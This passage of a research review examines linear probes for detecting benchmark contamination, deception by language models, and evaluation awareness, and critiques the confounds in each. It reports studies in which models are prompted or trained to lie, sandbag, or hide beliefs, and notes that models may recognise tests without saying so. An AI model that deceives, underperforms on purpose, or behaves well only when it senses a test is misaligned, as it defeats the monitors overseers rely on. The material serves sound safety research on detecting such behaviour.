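A similar confound arises when researchers use probes to detect benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They train a probe to separate suspect questions from ones the model has not seen. If the unseen questions are newer, the probe can rely on differences in topic instead of any sign that the model remembers the suspect ones. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that a classifier with no access to the model reached 86 per cent accuracy on WikiMIA, a dataset split by date.

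Braun's method first requires a reference set that text alone cannot distinguish from the suspect set. It then measures nuisance features, which are properties of the text that could separate the sets even without contamination, such as word use, character sequences, length, and how predictable the text is to another model.

Subtracting the accuracy of a classifier trained on these features from the probe's accuracy can make the probe look better than it is. In simulations without contamination, the rate of false alarms rose from 3 to 99 per cent as the number of control features grew from 96 to 1,200. The control classifier became less accurate because it had more weights to estimate from the same examples. The same problem could affect any comparison between a probe and a large word-count baseline.

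Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes across layers:

T = Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − P_ℓ), with Σ w_ℓ = 0

A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. P_ℓ, the control accuracy, is its accuracy at separating two groups of reference texts, chosen to differ in wording about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. Because the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, subtracting the same control accuracy from every layer would not change T. A memory signal equally strong in every layer would also cancel out, so the test can miss some contamination. The test shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time to see how large T becomes by chance.

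The most informative trial used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random half of a test file, repeated 7 or 50 times. Random assignment removes the link between label and text, even for confounds nobody has listed, and the nuisance classifier scored only about 51 per cent, as expected. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this was for the model with 7 repetitions rather than the one with 50. The estimate of P_ℓ varied with how the reference texts were divided, and including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, so Braun reported no detection. Even a positive result would have shown only that the probe outperformed the listed text features, and Braun recommends publishing the list so that others can add to it.

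## Deception by language models

A truth probe is not enough to monitor a language model for deception, because a speaker can say something false as a joke or by mistake, and can deceive with a true statement that leaves something out. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to detect deception itself. Their probe ranked deceptive responses above honest ones very well in several tests. But its two training classes differed in more than the intent to deceive, and in later tests it also flagged jokes and rehearsed lines.

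### Honest and dishonest instructions

Each training example is a short conversation with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A system prompt, the instruction that comes before the conversation, tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same true fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to both prompts. They leave the fact's last five tokens out of the probe's data, so the probe gets only the opening words, which could still lead to a truth or a falsehood.

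Let a(p, r) be the activation at some token of reply r after system prompt p. Each fact gives the probe the contrast

a(deceptive prompt, r) − a(honest prompt, r)

The reply's own contribution, including its topic, length and wording, cancels out. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused this design in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* and explain that the remaining difference should represent the model's intent to complete the fact deceptively. The probe is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, fitted at layer 22 of 80. Its score for a new response is the average of its scores on the response's tokens.

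The tests put the model in situations where it has a reason to deceive:

- **Insider trading:** the model plays a trader who has used inside information. It either reports this honestly or hides it, and in a second test it has to confirm an earlier lie.
- **Sandbagging:** the prompt tells the model to do badly on some tasks on purpose and behave normally on others.
- **Roleplaying:** the model plays a character with an incentive to lie, such as an athlete hiding an injury from a coach.

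The probe's AUROC was 0.964 on roleplaying, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was also above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. A monitor also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the averages for whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the deceptive roleplaying responses, although its AUROC didn't change.

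Bajwa and Poesio trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Four of their five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the AI Liar test, but the best reached only 0.706 on roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt makes one deceptive, whereas in roleplaying the answers differ. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap between their 0.706 and the 0.964 for the larger model. The test data may also explain part of it, because Bajwa and Poesio used an honest and a deceptive reply for every scenario, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used responses the model had generated itself.

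### What else the instruction changes

Using the same reply in both classes removes differences in the reply's text, but the two system prompts differ in several ways that have little to do with intent:

- Only the deceptive prompt brings up dishonesty as a topic.
- It asks the model to play a character unlike its usual role as a helpful assistant.
- It amounts to a request for false statements, so the probe could detect the request.
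- It makes a false ending more likely, so the activations may already represent the coming falsehood.
- The inserted reply is the beginning of a true statement, which suits the honest prompt better. After the deceptive prompt, the reply is less likely and less obedient.

All these differences match the training labels perfectly, as the benchmarks did in the study of reasoning types. Separating them requires test cases in which a statement is false, requested or in character without being deceptive. Adding more facts or testing on facts left out of training would not separate them.

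### Jokes, characters and recited lies

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built such cases and used them to test two of the original probes, one trained on the instructed pairs and one on roleplaying scenarios. Every response counts as honest, so any response a probe flags is a false positive.

| Test | Instructed-pairs probe | Roleplaying probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic statements | 87–100% | 87–100% |
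| A game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| An actor reciting a character's lie | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| An alien new to Earth | below 36% | below 36% |
| Paraphrasing or translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

Recital and translation both involve repeating a lie, such as a student's invented excuse for late work, so the text of a lie is not enough to trigger these probes. In the recital prompt, the model plays the student and is told that the excuse is made up, while in the translation prompt it plays a professional translator. Translations and paraphrases also often include explanatory sentences, which dilute an average over the whole response. The alien's rate may be low simply because the alien tells the truth, as in the published example, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country.

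The peasant is the most informative case because a peasant who says that the eye can see evil spirits is saying something false in character, though nobody asked for a falsehood. The roleplaying probe flagged almost all such statements, and the instructed-pairs probe flagged almost none. This suggests that the roleplaying probe responds to speaking in character and the instructed-pairs probe to a request for false statements, as we would expect from their training data. However, the roleplaying probe had the higher false-positive rate on every test, so part of the difference could come from a more lenient threshold.

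### Personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested more probes and used AUROC, which avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. They gave language models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and asked each persona roughly 100 yes-or-no questions. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

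In the basic test, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones a persona prompt, so a probe could get every answer right by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also inserted both answers after the same persona prompt. In three further tests, a suspected confound points the wrong way:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more likely.
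- **Persona's belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them and the right answer doesn't.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score the false answers as more honest.

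| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Roleplaying | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou and colleagues' honesty probe | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
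| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instructed-pairs probe did well in the basic test because of the system prompt, as did the "Did you lie?" probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. The DolusChat probe was trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, and its AUROC hardly changed. This probe and the one trained on factual statements seem to detect falsehood in what the model says. Three other probes, two of them made from a single question with the answers "yes" and "no", did badly even in the basic test.

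Von Klinski and colleagues attribute many of the failures to compliance. However, three probes that scored 0.105 or less on the compliance test scored above 0.82 with the shared persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against the instructions. Obeying a rule about brackets may be quite different from staying in character. A probe's performance also depends on more than its training examples. The instructed-pairs probe and Zou and colleagues' probe learned from nearly the same contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, but they used different fitting methods and layers, and only one failed with the shared prompt.

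The new probe was trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. In the last group, obeying the prompt means answering falsely, so the probe can't treat obedience as truth. As expected, it scored perfectly on the three confound tests, but it also did best on the personas, which were not in its training data. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so other confounds probably remain.

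The new probe detects falsehood, and would probably flag sarcasm too. A flat-earther who believes that the earth is flat isn't trying to mislead anyone, so a probe that responded only to intent should score about 0.5 on these personas. A score of 0.328 would count against it as a deception detector, because it means that the probe responds to something contrary to the truth.

### Text that gives the behaviour away

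A probe may also rely on text that states or implies what the model is doing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML workshop, 2026) measured this effect for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out revealing text, such as system prompts and the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. On models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

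*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words are removed. A probe with no evidence left would score 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that something in the edited text reversed the ranking. The result shows that these probes depend heavily on wording, but the activations may still distinguish the requests in other ways.

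Whether a probe is wrong to read such text depends on what the probe is for. An instruction to deceive is evidence that the model will deceive, so a monitor can reasonably use it. Removing good evidence would make any detector worse, so a drop in AUROC does not by itself show that the probe was wrong to use it. But an instruction to deceive is not the same as deception. Suppose that 50 of 100 conversations contain the instruction, and that the model obeys in 45 of them and never deceives otherwise. A probe that detected only the instruction would flag all 45 deceptive responses and 5 of the 55 honest ones, for an AUROC of about 0.95. Among the 50 conversations with the instruction, its AUROC would be 0.5, because it would flag every response.

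A probe that detects instructions to deceive would flag a model that refused to lie. Natarajan and colleagues found such a case when the model played a Boeing spokesperson under orders to protect the company's reputation, and the instructed-pairs probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The probe would also miss deception that nobody had asked for, which is what a monitor of deployed models most needs to catch. When the instruction appears in the text, a program could find it without access to the activations. A probe can legitimately use revealing text to predict deception in similar conversations, but high accuracy on those conversations is poor evidence that it detects deception itself.

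### Transfer between kinds of deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous deception, which the model chose because the situation rewarded it. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98 per cent accurate on instructed deception, averaged over the two classes. The best probe trained on instructed deception was 89 per cent accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero.

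The signal that transferred was fairly coarse. When Luikham trained probes on instructed deception to tell made-up claims, omissions and honest answers apart, the probes recognised only 16 per cent of spontaneous made-up claims and 39 per cent of omissions. Adding the directions to the activations changed the model's behaviour across settings. The direction learned from instructed deception raised the average rating for made-up claims in spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100. The direction therefore affects deceptive output, but a direction representing "follow an instruction to lie" could have the same effect. The directions that steered best also came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could hardly detect spontaneous deception.

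Probes transfer much less well to other kinds of deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested logistic regression probes on four kinds of lie in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each test after asking the model whether its last response was deceptive.

| Lie | AUROC of the general probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the same test |
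|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be something else, such as a human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the general probe tended to rate lies as more honest than honest answers. The high figures in the right-hand column show that the classes are separable, but each probe could have used features specific to its own test. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key for the test with wrong answers given in a harmful context. For responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the results conflicted with the key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers, so some of the "lies" may have been correct.

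Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something they apparently believed, and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence of the belief. One model believed that the user was female and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The instructed-pairs probe's accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was 85 per cent on the original models when they were prompted to lie and 52 per cent on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold accounts for part of the failure. The probe also did badly when the researchers only told the original model to keep the user's gender secret. Its performance therefore seems to depend on the kind of lie, even without the extra training.

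### A separate probe for each kind

Natarajan and colleagues responded to such failures by changing the prompts in the training pairs. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and tokens, then measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
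| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options compared. On Gemma, for example, the researchers tried only three layers, and including very early ones would probably have increased the share for layers. They conclude that the probes detect intent and not content. But the two classes differ only in the system prompt, so the prompt should matter most regardless of whether the probes detect intent, the request for a falsehood or the role. The result shows how sensitive the probes are to the prompt, but it doesn't show which of these they detect.

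They then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a few examples set aside for this, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict known facts, where the probe for lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The gain was only 0.001 when the model was explicitly asked to lie about its own identity.

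0.797 is somewhat too high as an estimate for new data, because the probe that scores best of 16 on the test data does so partly by luck. When the researchers chose a probe on one half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance, so most of the choice was not just luck. A harder test is to choose the probe in advance from the name of the deception. In 16 artificial datasets, each made for one kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in 8, where chance would give 3, and it beat the original probe in 12.

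Specialisation therefore helps, but the kinds of deception are not cleanly separate. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. Developers must also know which kind of deception to expect. Cooney and colleagues used Natarajan and colleagues' varied training data to train a general probe for each of 31 models. Median accuracy on prompted lies was 81 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the original data. The newer data raised accuracy from 84 to 92 per cent on one Qwen model and lowered it from 95 to 82 per cent on another. This experiment did not test probes matched to one kind of lie.

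### Choosing which components to use

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the training data fixed and restricted the directions the probe could use. They trained probes on roleplaying in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They excluded ambiguous responses, which made up 38 per cent of the four datasets, and represented each activation by its first 100 principal components.

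They first searched for the components that transfer best. They started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target test, then measured performance on other examples from the same test. The probe's weights always came from roleplaying. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components.

This search needs labelled examples of the deception to be detected. To avoid this requirement, Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the roleplaying examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described the contrast and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6 out of 10, and the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 twice.

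| Test | All directions | Chosen by GPT-5-mini | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The chosen components closed 78 per cent of the gap on insider trading but only 25 per cent on sandbagging. On the test in which the trader must confirm an earlier lie, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, and selecting components made little difference. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred best, which suggests that it relied partly on features specific to roleplaying.

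Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but the search does not show that the tests share a concept of deception. If each component's relation to roleplaying deception were unrelated to its relation to sandbagging, about half of the 100 roleplaying weights would still have the right sign for sandbagging by chance, and a search with sandbagging labels could pick them out. Testing on other sandbagging examples would not reveal this. Repeating the search with shuffled roleplaying labels would show how much of the result comes from selection alone.

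The components selected for the three tests also overlap very little. Five were selected for two tests, compared with about four expected by chance, and none was selected for all three. The two insider-trading tests share no components, although they involve the same trader.

GPT-5-mini's selection is better evidence of transfer because it used no target labels. According to its descriptions, some of the useful components contrast denial or deflection with specific details, and others pick out the hedged style of public relations. Liars often talk this way, but so do honest people who deny a false accusation or protect their privacy. A probe can therefore transfer better even though its score still mixes deception with other signals.

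### Several concepts or one measured badly

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes different forms and that developers should not look for a universal detector. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, worked well on the others. They mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. But a probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general direction exists.

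The joint probe's success doesn't show that a shared concept exists, because the probe could also succeed without one. The table compares two made-up networks. Each set of three numbers shows how one kind of deception shifts the activation. The probes use the difference of means.

| | Separate concepts | One concept with confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic lie | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| Concealment | (0, 2, 0) | (1, −3, 0) |
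| Evasion, not in the training data | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Joint probe for the first two kinds | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Effect of sycophantic lies on its score | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of concealment on its score | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of evasion on its score | 0 | 1 |

In both networks, a probe trained only on sycophantic lies fails on concealment, while the joint probe detects both kinds of deception. The two networks' results differ only on evasion, which was absent from training. A convincing test of a general deception probe would therefore exclude whole kinds of deception from training, not just some examples of each.

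Ying and colleagues also removed four general directions and found that probes could still detect each kind of truth, using directions that hardly worked for the other kinds. These directions could represent separate concepts or confounds specific to each dataset. Steering gives somewhat stronger evidence for separate concepts. Moving activations along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while moving them along the general direction made it slightly less confident.

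Their geometric explanation of transfer adds less than it seems to. They compare two probe directions with

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. But it is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the two probes was trained on that kind of data and separates it almost perfectly, so a high correlation with its scores nearly guarantees a high AUROC.

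Some of the apparent variety comes from the labels. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a supposed mathematics professor may be flattering the professor, or it may have been persuaded, in which case it isn't lying and a truth probe should not flag it. In another of Ying and colleagues' tests, the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, so the test counts true statements as lies because they defy the user's expectations. A perfect truth probe would get every pair in that test wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue more generally that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

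Bad measurement therefore explains much of the failure to transfer. Von Klinski and colleagues improved detection across 15 personas by removing confounds from a single probe's training data, and Luikham found that instructed and spontaneous deception share a large component. But a probe for false statements cannot cover every kind of deception, because a misleading omission may contain nothing false. A general probe would need to detect the intent to mislead, and none of these training sets separates that intent from the instructions, roles and falsehoods that accompany it.

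## Whether a model senses that it is being tested

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), it has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

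Several groups have tried to detect evaluation awareness with difference-of-means probes, and some have compared the probes' scores across small and large models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that such scores depend much more on the wording of the training prompts than on the model.

### Building the direction

Researchers could ask a model whether it is being tested, but the question itself suggests a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Researchers could also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When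 asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so counting such remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

The probe direction is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues built theirs for Llama-3.3-70B from questions about whether the model is being evaluated, with "yes" as the answer in one version and "no" in the other. A new prompt's score is the average dot product of its activations with this direction.

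They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as deployment (ordinary use). At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length. The probe also classified all of the insider-trading prompts and 94 per cent of the sandbagging prompts in two deception datasets as tests. But adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had little effect. When a prompt told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, this steering recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent.

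### Two trends with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the score

S = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

which is 0 for no separation and 0.5 for perfect separation. The score rose with model size, and they described the increase as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing reports that these models had seen benchmark questions in training.

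Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found that probe AUROC did not rise steadily with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as the models grew. The layer where probes worked best tended to be late in small models and early in large ones.

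The probe's AUROC was a poor guide to how accurately the models classified the same prompts when asked. The smallest Llama 3.2 had the highest AUROC, 0.873, but classified only 51 per cent of the prompts correctly. The smallest Gemma 2 classified 77 per cent correctly, with an AUROC of 0.756.

### Thirty-six versions of the same contrast

A prompt can present a task as a test in many ways, and the method doesn't specify which to use. Noël wrote six test framings, including a benchmark, a certification and a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six deployment framings, including a private chat, a coding session and an agent partway through a job. All 36 pairings of a test framing with a deployment framing used the same task text, so only the framing could cause differences between their directions.

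The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models and the same 400 test prompts as the earlier studies. These are the scores when the test framing was always the monitored trial:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
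| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The column headings give parameter counts in billions, and the correlation uses their logarithms. The 36 combinations gave 21 positive and 15 negative correlations, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. A researcher could therefore have reported a positive or a negative trend, depending on which description of ordinary use they chose.

Correlations based on four models are weak evidence of any trend. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and one at least as far from zero as +0.94 would occur 6 per cent of the time. To check whether the differences between wordings were just noise in the test prompts, Noël split the prompts in half and recomputed every slope on each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, so each wording gives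 a fairly reproducible trend on these four models, though the trend may not hold for others.

Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2. The correlations between model size and score were again positive in some cases and negative in others, but two thirds were positive for Qwen3 and 83 per cent for OLMo-2, so larger models usually scored higher. A researcher who tested only one wording would still have had a one-in-three chance of finding the opposite in Qwen3 and a one-in-six chance in OLMo-2.

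### What the directions share

Directions built from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For different pairs of framings, the average was only 0.37. The first figure is so high because the task text cancels out, as the replies did in the deception training pairs. This high similarity shows that Noël measured the effect of each framing precisely, but it doesn't show that the effect represents awareness of a test.

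Of the variance in the directions, 27 per cent was common to all the framings, 40 per cent was specific to the test framing and 32 per cent to the deployment framing. For directions of equal length, these shares predict the cosine similarities:

- **Same test framing:** 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67
- **Same deployment framing:** 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59
- **No framing in common:** 0.27

Each direction can be compared with 35 others, of which five share its test framing, five share its deployment framing and 25 share neither. The observed average similarity of 0.37 includes the pairs that share a framing, so two researchers who wrote both prompts independently should expect a similarity nearer 0.27, an angle of about 74 degrees.

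Averaging directions over many framings would keep what they have in common and shrink what differs. The common part might represent being tested, or something else that appears in all six test framings, such as being watched or scored. The framings also describe different situations, so some of the disagreement between directions could arise because models represent a monitored trial and a benchmark differently.

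### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on how the measurement is done. In an essay exam, for example, marks depend on the student, the examiner and the question. A strict examiner who lowers every mark equally doesn't change the ranking of the students. But if each examiner favours different students, the ranking depends on who marks the essays. Here the models correspond to the students, the wordings to the examiners and the test prompts to the questions.

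The theory splits the variance of the scores into parts. Let M be the variance between models, W the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I the same for sets of test prompts, and R the remainder that affects comparisons. With k wordings and n sets of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is:

M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

A reliability of 1 means that new wordings and test prompts would give the same comparison, and 0 means that the comparison gives no information about the models.

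On the four Qwen2.5 models, M was only 0.8 per cent of the total variance, and reliability with a single wording was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise reliability only to 0.021, because I/n and R/(kn) would vanish, leaving M/(M + W), and W is about 47 times M. Unlimited wordings with the original test prompts would raise it to 0.541.

In the table of scores, the smallest model scores higher than the largest with the private-chat framing (0.242 against 0.188) but lower with the agent framing (0.170 against 0.217). More test prompts would make the scores more precise, but the two framings would still rank the models differently.

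A low M alone does not show that the method is bad, because even a perfect probe would find no variance between the four models if they were equally aware of being tested. Averaged over wordings, their scores differed by only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in Manek's results. The large W is better evidence against the method, because it means that the choice of wording changes which model seems more aware. Natarajan and colleagues found that deception probes are similarly sensitive to prompts.

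Noël's estimates also vary between model families. The models accounted for 3.2 per cent of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2. Ten wordings would be enough to reach the conventional reliability level of 0.80 in OLMo-2, but adding wordings in Qwen2.5 would not achieve that reliability without also adding test prompts.

Details that papers often leave out had an even larger effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published descriptions but differed, for example, in which tokens they averaged and how they encoded line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component. Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect when they changed the template that formats conversations for one model.

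### A direction with no information about tests

The labels of the 400 test prompts are also confounded with format, because the prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction that responds to format will separate the two groups to some extent, much as in the study of reasoning types.

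Noël therefore measured how well a direction would score if it carried no information about tests. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations for the two answers to the i-th question in the published training set. The control direction is:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

If every sᵢ is 1, this is the published direction. For the control, each sᵢ is randomly 1 or −1, which reverses the difference between the answers for some questions. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to a probe with no trained weights. If the signs don't balance, some of the original contrast can remain by chance, but entirely random vectors, made to change between layers as smoothly as real directions do, scored about as well.

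Noël compared the control with Manek's published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code formatted the prompts in two ways, which made eight comparisons. The control scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the control scored 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

The control scores so well partly because the two groups of prompts differ along many directions, and a random direction picks up some of these differences. The scoring method also raises the control's score by choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers and ignoring the sign. Nguyen and colleagues tested random directions without this advantage, at a fixed layer chosen because the real probe did well there, so their low AUROC of 0.517 doesn't rule out the problem.

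The relevant test is whether the real direction scores higher than control directions usually do. A control that reaches 70 per cent of its score doesn't make 70 per cent of that score spurious. With one format, the real direction scored at least two standard deviations above the control average in one of the four models. With the other format, it did so in two of the other three, so no model passed with both formats.

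### Separating the test from its format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used probes on Llama-3.1-8B to try to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. Devbunova trained one probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The training data for a second probe also included the opening lines of dialogues in a benchmark, labelled as tests, and user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, labelled as deployment. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as tests.

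| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe clearly responds to format. Devbunova concludes that the second learned the concept of evaluation, but it could instead have learned to recognise the four groups, which came from different sources or had been rewritten. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two distinct groups from two others. The opening line of a dialogue may give a model no reason to suspect a test, so the first probe's 0 per cent isn't clearly a mistake.

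Some models may also recognise tests by their format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts as tests or deployment and explain why. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 per cent of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60 per cent of those given by the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion. These explanations may not reflect how the models decide. If they do, a probe that responds to format could correctly predict what a small model would recognise as a test, but it would fail on a realistic test that a larger model recognises in other ways.

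### How far the criticism reaches

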